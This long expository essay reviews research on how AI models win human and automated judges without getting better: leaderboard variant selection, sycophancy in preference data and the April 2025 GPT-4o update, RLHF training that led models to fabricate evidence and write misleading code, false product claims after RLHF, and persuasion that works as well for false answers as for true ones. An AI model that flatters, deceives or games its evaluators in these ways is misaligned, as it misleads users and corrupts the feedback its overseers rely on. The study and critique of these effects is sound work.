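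LMArena answered in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores of the identical copies fell within each other's margins of error. This is true, but it does not answer the objection, because a provider that can choose to publish only the higher of two scores benefits from that error.

A provider gains more from luck when its variants receive fewer votes. Against evenly matched opponents, a rating based on n votes has a standard error of roughly 347/√n points, which is 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6.3 points for 3,000. The best of 50 identical variants will on average score 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 25 points with 1,000 votes each and 14 points with 3,000. LMArena estimated a similar gain of around 11 points for 50 variants and 3,000 votes, enough to turn an even match into an apparent win rate of 51.6%.

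Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures conflict. Their summary of findings gives about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20 variants. LMArena objected that such numbers depend on how widely the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose themselves. The objection is fair, and the simulation is weak evidence of how large the effect is in practice.

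LMArena also argued that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive after a model's release. This is true if the advantage came from luck, but if voters really do prefer the winning variant, its lead will remain. LMArena regards this as a benefit, because the provider has used the arena to find its best model. It is a benefit if the variant won by being more accurate, but a variant that won through emojis and padding will also keep its lead, because the new voters share the tastes of the old ones.

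Testing in the arena also gives providers data for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all arena data. They also trained a model on mixtures of arena data and other examples. Raising the share of arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test built from arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. It brought little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result would not necessarily hold for human votes.

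In October 2026 Arena reported training image models on 5 million of its own votes, combined with scores for explicit criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard. Optimising for arena votes can evidently raise a model's arena rank, but the rank alone cannot show whether the pictures improved by any other standard.

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, thought LMArena's first public replies had avoided the issue of providers choosing their best score. He asked LMArena to publish the number of variants behind each top model and the scores of those the provider had dropped. Singh and colleagues wanted a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time.

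Arena has adopted neither proposal. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, in force in October 2026, any provider may test multiple unreleased variants, as capacity allows. Arena shares the results with the provider privately. The provider can withdraw a variant before testing ends but cannot stop tests of a model that is already public.

Arena has tightened other rules since the Maverick affair. A provider that wants a score listed before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model that it first tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. These changes deal with model substitution and most of the luck in selection, but providers can still search privately for the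 variant that best suits the voters.

### How much voters reward surface features

The case against the arena depends on how strongly voters respond to surface features, and newer data suggests that they may respond less strongly than the 2024 figures implied. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reports on a study that ran through June 2026. Prolific recruits people for research and sells human evaluation of AI, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human judges are reliable. Participants from the general population of Britain and the United States each talked to two unnamed models about a subject of their choice and then picked an overall winner. The study collected 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models.

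Prolific used language models to score the conversations on features such as how far an answer achieved the user's goal and how much it flattered the user. It then counted "taste wins", in which the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering, and "cheap wins", in which a less effective answer won while being longer or more flattering. Taste wins were 2.49 times as common as cheap wins.

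This ratio leaves out most of the votes. Prolific says that the share of contests decided on surface features rose from 6.6% towards 9% between mid-2025 and 2026, while the lead of taste wins over cheap wins narrowed from about 10 percentage points to about 6. If the contests decided on surface features are the cheap wins, taste wins and cheap wins together make up only about a quarter of all contests. In the rest, substance and surface favoured the same answer or the differences were too small to classify.

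A second analysis used 49,383 votes and expressed each feature's effect as an odds ratio. This is the factor by which the odds of winning (the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing) change when one answer's advantage on a feature grows by one standard deviation. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 1.33 means that this increase raises the win rate in an even match from 50% to 57%.

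| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio within models | Within-model effect on an even match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 | 50% → 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 50% → 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 50% → 49% |

The pooled figures compare answers regardless of which models wrote them. The within-model figures come from a regression that also estimates each model's Bradley–Terry strength, as style control does. They show whether a model does better against the same opponents when its answer is more flattering than usual.

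HUMAINE's result for length is the opposite of what LMSYS found in 2024. LMSYS's coefficient of 0.249 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.28, if its unit is also one standard deviation, whereas longer answers in HUMAINE did slightly worse. The voters may explain the difference, because arena users are volunteers who seek out the site, while HUMAINE recruited its participants through Prolific. The models had also changed, and perhaps most of them now write at a length where more words no longer help. Human judges' preference for long answers varies, so an adjustment that suits one group at one time may be wrong for another.

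Flattery won votes, though the within-model effect of sycophancy is about 40% of the pooled effect on the log-odds scale. Prolific attributes the other 60% to differences between models, explaining that some weak models happen to be sycophantic. That explanation seems backwards, because flattering models that lose often would lower the pooled effect. The pooled effect can be larger than the within-model effect only if models that win more often also flatter more.

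The within-model figure of 1.12 may also be too low. If a model always flatters, the regression attributes the votes it gains by flattery to the model's strength instead of to sycophancy. A reward model trained on the raw votes would not be trained to separate the effect of flattery from model strength, so it could learn to reward flattery at the pooled rate. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

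All of these results rely on language models to judge substance. If the scoring model rates answers as effective because they are confident and well organised, some wins due to presentation will be counted as taste wins. Prolific does not release the conversations, so outsiders cannot check the scores. The measured features also leave much unexplained, since Prolific could predict the winner only about 66% of the time using everything it could extract from a conversation.

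Votes differed most clearly from the scoring model's marks on reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The scoring model gave them top marks for helpfulness and completeness, but they finished in the bottom half with voters, who found them careful and clinical. Answers with well-calibrated confidence also did slightly worse than others (odds ratio 0.91).

Prolific produced its own version of style control, a ranking that removes the effects of three surface features (sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence). It was almost identical to the ordinary ranking, with a correlation of 0.99, although Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 5th to 10th and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 9th to 6th. But a ranking cannot show a change that affects every model equally. If all developers trained their models to flatter a little more, each model could keep its place while the answers got worse.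 Prolific has found no sign of this so far, since newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. It did find that surface features were deciding a growing share of contests, which it attributes to models becoming more evenly matched in substance.

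## Winning by flattering or agreeing with the judge

HUMAINE's voters judged conversations on subjects they had chosen, and they slightly favoured flattering answers. When the judge is also the user, a model can raise its rating by agreeing with the user's opinion or praising the user's work. This is sycophancy when the agreement or praise goes beyond what the facts support.

A reward model passes this preference on to the models that developers train with it. Suppose that judges choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that agreeing with the judge adds a bonus b to the logarithm of an answer's strength. If two answers are equally good and only one agrees, that one wins with log-odds b. A reward model that predicts these choices well will give agreeing answers the same bonus. Developers then train a language model on the reward, with a KL penalty of strength λ. The model that does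 best under this objective has

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ),

where r(y) is the reward model's score for output y, and π₀ and π are the output's probabilities before and after training. Training therefore multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(b/λ) when the alternative is an equally good answer that disagrees.

If judges pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time, b is 0.20. With λ = 0.1, the odds of agreeing grow about sevenfold, so a model that used to agree in 10% of such cases ends up agreeing in about 45%. A preference too weak to stand out in a win rate can therefore greatly change a model's behaviour. If the agreeing answer is worse, training favours it only where the bonus for agreeing exceeds the loss of quality that judges notice.

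### Agreement in human preference data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether people favor answers that agree with the user in HH-RLHF, a public set of human choices between chatbot answers collected by the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used a regression to predict which answer people chose. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

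The same team wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. The 95% figure overstates the reward for agreement, because the bare corrections gave no detail and the team had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 drafts.

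Human judges also usually chose the correction that came with an explanation, but did so less often as the misconceptions got harder. These judges were crowdworkers who did not hold the misconception, so their mistakes show how convincing a wrong answer can be to someone who cannot check it, rather than how much judges like being agreed with.

Agreeing with the user is also often correct. To account for this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, classified each user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on before looking at the answers. They used a language model to score how far each answer agreed with the user in three datasets of human choices.

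| Dataset | Judges | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors with their own prompts | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding pairs in which both answers were equally agreeable, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was legitimate. For valid factual claims, the preferred answer was more agreeable about 14 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable, in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

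The results are more worrying for invalid claims about morals or relationships, where the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Of the three groups of judges, only Arena visitors were using the chatbot for their own purposes, so we would expect this pattern if people reward agreement more when their own conduct is in question. But the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, any of which could contribute to the gap.

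Replacing the user with an LLM judge does not necessarily remove the bonus for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an LLM judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small Llama model on scoring instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was about three points higher when the values were emphasised than when they were suppressed. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

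### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which user feedback probably had this effect. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

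OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

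Before the release, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who received the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process. It released the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well.

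The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs ratings and users' choices between answers. If users favoured flattery, it would have scored well on both the test and the new reward signal. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour rather than by their satisfaction as customers.

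OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also committed to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results are good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users opt into an early trial. In its first account, it had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

These accounts are good evidence of how the decision was made but weaker evidence of the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the thumbs signal but kept the other changes.

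### Sycophancy before preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) questions how much of the sycophancy in finished models comes from human preferences. It tested three open model families after pre-training (learning to predict text), supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training.

On a test of social sycophancy, the models scored 41% to 53% after pre-training, 75% to 84% after supervised fine-tuning, and 74% to 88% after preference training. Across three tests and three model families, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began.

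Evidence is mixed on whether pretrained models are already sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one early study found sycophancy in these models but that a later test of OpenAI's base models did not reproduce the result.

This work weakens the claim that preference training creates most sycophancy, but preference training can still produce some of it. Sharma and colleagues point out that a reward model which strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out. Human preferences may also influence a model before preference training begins. OpenAI says that its example answers come from people or existing models, and an existing model may already have learned to please users. The work also covers only three open model families, so it doesn't show what happens when a company trains on ratings from its own customers. A sycophantic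 answer can win votes from a judge who likes agreement, wherever the model learned sycophancy.

### Models and human advisers

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 11 models with those of people on 3,027 requests for personal advice. The human answers came from Reddit and professional advice columnists. GPT-4o labelled every answer for three behaviours, and its labels matched the majority view of three expert annotators at least 83% of the time.

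| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or views | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids giving direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

The gaps are large, but the human answers are an unusual reference. Many are top-voted Reddit replies, chosen mostly by bystanders, whereas a chatbot's developers get feedback from the person who asked. Bystanders can like blunt advice that the person receiving it dislikes, so some of the difference may come from who was judging. Validation can also be part of good advice, so a higher rate of it doesn't prove that the advice is worse.

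ELEPHANT therefore includes cases where affirmation is harder to defend. It uses 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post used, the consensus was that the poster was in the wrong. Across the three behaviours, models scored on average 46 points higher than people. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception, validating these posters about as often as people did and accepting their framing 21 points less often.

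A model might simply have different moral standards from Reddit's. To test this, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts in which the forum had cleared the writer and used GPT-4o to retell each story from the other party's side. They asked each model for a one-word verdict on both versions. On average, models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs, compared with 25% if verdicts were random. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for the smallest Llama model.

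Clearing both sides is inconsistent, but flattery is only one possible reason. The model could instead be lenient or accept whatever account it reads. Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the stories in the third person, so that the user was no longer asking about their own conduct. GPT-4o still cleared both sides in 35% of pairs, down from 40%, and the largest Llama model's rate hardly changed. But GPT-4o's rate of validating both sides fell from 69% to 29%. Most of the contradictory verdicts therefore did not depend on the user being involved, although the comforting language depended on it heavily.

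### Ratings and judgement in advice experiments

ELEPHANT measures only what models write. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, on how users rate model responses and what users do after reading them.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit post whose writer the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed the writer's actions or agreed with the forum. The first also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of the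 sycophantic version on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Reply style varied (804 people) | Stated source varied (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

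Higher ratings alongside worse judgement are strong evidence of judge exploitation, and the first two experiments come close to showing both. The forum's verdict is a standard independent of the participants, and endorsement moved them away from it while raising their opinion of the advice. The standard is only a consensus of Reddit users, but Cheng and colleagues chose cases where that consensus was clear.

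The live chats are more realistic but harder to interpret, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts and no outsider had established who was at fault. Participants who left the chat surer that they were right may have been right, and those who had done nothing wrong had less reason to apologise.

The comparison chatbot also complicates the result. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), it was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compares a supportive chatbot with a critical one. Some of the difference may have come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves too much, and users had good reason to rate it poorly when it condemned them whatever they had done. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and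 explain that participants often read neutral replies as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) did use a neutral chatbot. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This counts against the broadest reading of the *Science* results, though those results concerned different outcomes, namely people's belief that they were right and their willingness to repair. The preference for sycophancy held up better. When 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, they tended to choose the sycophantic one to continue with. In another part of the research, participants were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions after using the sycophantic chatbot than after using the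 neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7).

In the *Science* study, endorsing participants' actions changed their belief that they were right and their willingness to repair the conflict, but a warm style had no significant effect on either. A model that wins by being kind, without telling people they did nothing wrong, may therefore be giving advice that people find easier to hear.

People's ratings of a reply can also change without changing how much it influences them. Participants who thought a reply came from a person rated it higher than those who thought it came from an AI, but it affected both groups' judgement about equally. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that, in a study of 2,800 people, warnings changed how participants saw a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its effect on them. Judges who have learned to distrust flattery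 may therefore still be swayed by it.

In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng accepted that the experiments establish a causal link but questioned the methods and their interpretation. The researchers agreed in their response that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each.

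### Changing only the user's opinion

An opinion-swap test avoids the need for a human baseline. Sharma and colleagues asked five AI assistants to comment on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. They first requested feedback with no opinion attached, then repeated the request with a sentence saying that the user really liked the text, or really disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether each new comment was more positive than the original one. The measure of sycophancy is

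P(more positive | user likes the text) − P(more positive | user dislikes the text).

The text is identical in both cases, so an assessment based only on its quality would give a score near zero. Instead, the assistants gave more positive feedback on texts the user liked and more negative feedback on those the user disliked.

The same idea can separate the effect of agreement on a judge from the effect of quality. Take two fixed answers, A and B, that support opposite views, and let d be A's quality advantage in the judge's view, measured in log-odds. If agreeing with the user adds a bonus b to an answer's log-odds of winning, A wins with log-odds d + b when the user agrees with A and d − b when the user agrees with B. The average of these two values is d, and half their difference is b.

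Suppose that A wins 70% of the time with users who share its view and 40% with users who hold the opposite view. Then d is 0.22, so A would win about 55% of comparisons on quality alone. The bonus b is 0.63, so an answer would win about 65% of comparisons against an equally good one just by agreeing with the user. An evaluator who tested only users on A's side would measure a 70% win rate, when A's quality accounts for only about 55%.

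This test works best on reward models and LLM judges, because a researcher can change one sentence of the prompt and score the same answers again. Researchers can't randomly assign real opinions to people, and people with opposite views may also differ in what they know.

Some sensitivity to the user's opinion is reasonable. A user's belief about a fact can be evidence, especially if the user knows the subject, and a teacher may speak more gently to a poem's author than to a stranger who dislikes it. Good feedback can be gentle, but it shouldn't leave out a mistake because the user is proud of the work. A careful test would therefore score tone separately from the verdict and the errors pointed out.

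### Sycophancy in current models

Sycophancy remains common in 2026, although the trend is unclear. Gubailovsky's *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more*, a Russian news report, describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. The study found that nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had grown worse, including agreeing too readily with users. HUMAINE, by contrast, found newer models no more sycophantic than older ones. In November, BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reported on research by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate science when users pushed back.

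Different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. In ELEPHANT, GPT-4o was among the more sycophantic models and Gemini the least, the reverse of an earlier result on factual questions. Reasoning may reduce some forms of sycophancy. Wang (2026) extended ELEPHANT's two-sided test to the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* and found less moral sycophancy.

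Many assistants now remember their users, which adds a newer source of pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points when a matching user profile came directly before the question. Earlier conversations that revealed a persona also raised the rate, even when the persona was someone else's, while long passages of unrelated analysis lowered it slightly. Evaluations that start every conversation without user history will therefore tend to underestimate how often a model agrees inappropriately with its most frequent users.

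## Winning over judges who cannot check the answer

A judge who has no prior opinion and wants only the correct answer can still choose a wrong one. Checking an answer may take an hour of reading or a specialist's training, and many judges lack the time or the expertise. They rely on signs that usually accompany correct answers, such as a confident tone, a fluent explanation, quotations and statistics. These signs are useful as long as they are harder to produce for a wrong answer than for a right one, but a language model can easily produce them for either.

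Suppose that a judge sees one answer at a time and approves or rejects it. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, t the probability that the judge approves a correct answer, and f the probability that the judge approves a wrong one. The approval rate is

A = c × t + (1 − c) × f.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the judge approves 70% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The judge then approves 55% of all answers. If the wrong answers become more convincing and the judge approves 65% of them, overall approval rises to 67.5% with no more correct answers. To gain as much through accuracy alone, the model would have to go from 50% correct to about 92%. Turning a wrong answer into a correct one raises expected approval only by the difference between the two approval rates, so training on approval rewards correctness less when the judge is worse at telling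 correct answers from wrong ones.

### Approval and correctness before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval and correctness separately. Their reading task used questions from the QuALITY dataset about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. A model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges, hired through the freelance site Upwork, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Judges in both tasks earned more for correct decisions.

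The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even then. The team trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model trained on human judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions and once with one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the judges in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

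| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted | Judges' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Arena-based reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. If it had stayed exactly constant, the table would also show where the extra approval came from, because approving a wrong output raises the error rate and approving a correct one lowers it. With the task-specific reward model, more approvals of wrong answers would have raised the approval rate by 10.8 points, and fewer approvals of correct answers would have lowered it by 4.8. In programming, wrong programs would account for nearly all of the rise.

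After training, the reading model's wrong answers came with more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model's wrong programs became more complicated and harder to read, and they often passed all the tests that the judges wrote. Judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540), so they were not simply putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled judges far less often.

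### The dispute over the training set-up

Three researchers who had planned to build on this work later examined its code and concluded that faults in the set-up, rather than ordinary RLHF, might explain much of the result. In the reading task, the training software cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage, which usually left too little information to answer the question. The reward models saw the question, the two options and the model's argument but none of the story, so they had no way to recognise the right answer.

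The critics also noticed that the models they trained with the original code gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that the original team supplied already answered B 88.5% of the time.

The critics then reran one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the Arena-based reward model. They switched to a model that could take in a whole story, showed the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose along with the reward, whereas with the original code it had fallen somewhat. When they reintroduced the missing-text problem but kept their other changes, accuracy was much lower but still did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text evidently mattered a great deal, but the new model or the reasoning step must also have helped prevent the original fall in accuracy.

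The critics did not repeat the human experiments or rerun the programming task. They found that a length limit in the programming task cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. They thought this might explain part of the result but would have been somewhat surprised if it explained most of it. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only whether this experiment shows how strongly that incentive acts in a normal training run.

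The original team replied that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long inputs. It had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. The critics objected that the paper never mentioned this choice. The team still called the deception unintended, but conceded that people could reasonably disagree about what counts as unintended.

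A reward model that cannot see the story is a fair substitute for a judge who cannot check the answer. But the human judges in the reading task had the story, so the reward model was a weaker judge than the people it was supposed to represent. Withholding most of the story from the model being trained is harder to defend, because training could then improve little except persuasion. The human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but this is poor evidence that a model with the necessary information would have learned the same behaviour.

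*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a small Llama model as a shopping assistant in a simulation where users could see a product's price but not its other features. When the model had no information about the feature a user wanted, it claimed the product had that feature in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. When its information showed that the feature was missing or unsuitable, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%, an increase that missing information cannot explain. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's internal probabilities and found that after RLHF it had mostly stopped reporting what it represented as true, though the representation itself had changed much less.

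### Models against human persuaders

Persuasion contests test whether models can sway people better than other people can. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some studies found models equal or superior to human communicators while others found them worse, and attributes much of the variation to context. One early experiment, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would end up agreeing more were 81.7% higher than in debates between people. Without that information, the odds were 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily have been chance.

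Later work set models against much stronger human opponents. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to rate their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation. AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win up to £1,000. After about eight hours of coaching based on the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

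The gap between the AI and the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

As with long answers in the arena, winning by making more claims is not necessarily exploitation, but listeners hardly distinguished accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Across the experimental conditions, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

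*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment with the same lead author, examined how making a model more persuasive affects its accuracy. It tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. But with this instruction, only 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

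The team also trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion, and used it to pick the highest-scoring of at least 12 drafts per turn. For open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

Falsehoods themselves did not seem to persuade people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making as many claims as possible, and a model isn't penalized for false claims that listeners don't notice.

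Checking each claim would not fully solve the problem either. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that a model instructed to use only accurate information still raised belief in conspiracy theories, though less than it did without that instruction. The model could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that made them harmless.

### Comparing true and false answers

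Policy debates rarely have an agreed correct answer, so testing whether a persuader has left people better informed requires questions that do. Persuasion exploits the judge to the extent that it works as well for false answers as for true ones, because it then raises the persuader's score without helping the judge find the truth.

To measure this, researchers can assign the persuader the correct answer or the wrong one by a coin toss. Suppose there are two options, and let t and f now be the probabilities that the judge chooses the persuader's answer when it is true and when it is false. Then

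persuader's win rate = (t + f) / 2
judge's accuracy = 1/2 + (t − f) / 2.

If t and f rise equally, the win rate rises but accuracy doesn't change. A control group that answers alone shows what t and f would have been without persuasion.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. People took a ten-question quiz with a cash reward for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded. The table applies the two formulas to the accuracy figures.

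| Persuader | Persuader's answer chosen when true (t) | When false (f) | Win rate | Quiz-taker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 29.8% | 50.0% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 37.6% | 57.8% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 44.9% | 63.7% | 68.8% |

Claude was the better persuader by about six points, and the people it talked to did slightly worse on the quiz. Because people started at 70%, their scores had less room to rise than to fall, which may exaggerate the harm. On the log-odds scale, which largely corrects for this, Claude moved people towards true answers by 0.69 and towards false ones by 0.65, compared with 0.41 and 0.35 for human persuaders. Claude was more persuasive in both directions, but its advantage when arguing for true answers was no larger than the humans'.

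The paper's separate figures for how often people followed the persuader are more favorable to both Claude and the human persuaders. When the persuader argued for a true answer, people followed Claude 89% of the time and human persuaders 85% of the time. By these figures, persuasion helped true answers more than false ones, but Claude's lead over human persuaders was still larger for false answers (10 points) than for true ones (3 points).

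Strong persuasion can still be useful if the persuader is usually right. Based on the accuracy figures, Claude would improve quiz scores if it argued for the correct answer more than about 55% of the time. Above about 62%, it would improve them more than an equally reliable human persuader would.

Claude's success at persuasion also fell by about one point with each question, mainly because quiz-takers grew less willing to accept its false answers. In a follow-up, the model DeepSeek v3 was significantly more persuasive than the earlier human persuaders only when it argued for false answers.

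Liu and colleagues traced part of Claude's advantage to words expressing complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely". In the 2026 contest with debaters, however, the AI used fewer such words than people did and still won. Different models may persuade in different ways, and a judge who learns to distrust one sign of confidence may still be swayed by another.

How much being right helps an adviser persuade a judge seems to depend on what the judge already knows. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with an adviser whose position the researchers had assigned. In the first two experiments, the first conversation was about a question the participant had answered confidently. When the adviser disagreed, it persuaded people 84% of the time if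 it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On questions where participants were unsure, being right gave the adviser no advantage. In the first experiment, it persuaded them 76% of the time with true answers and 82% with false ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

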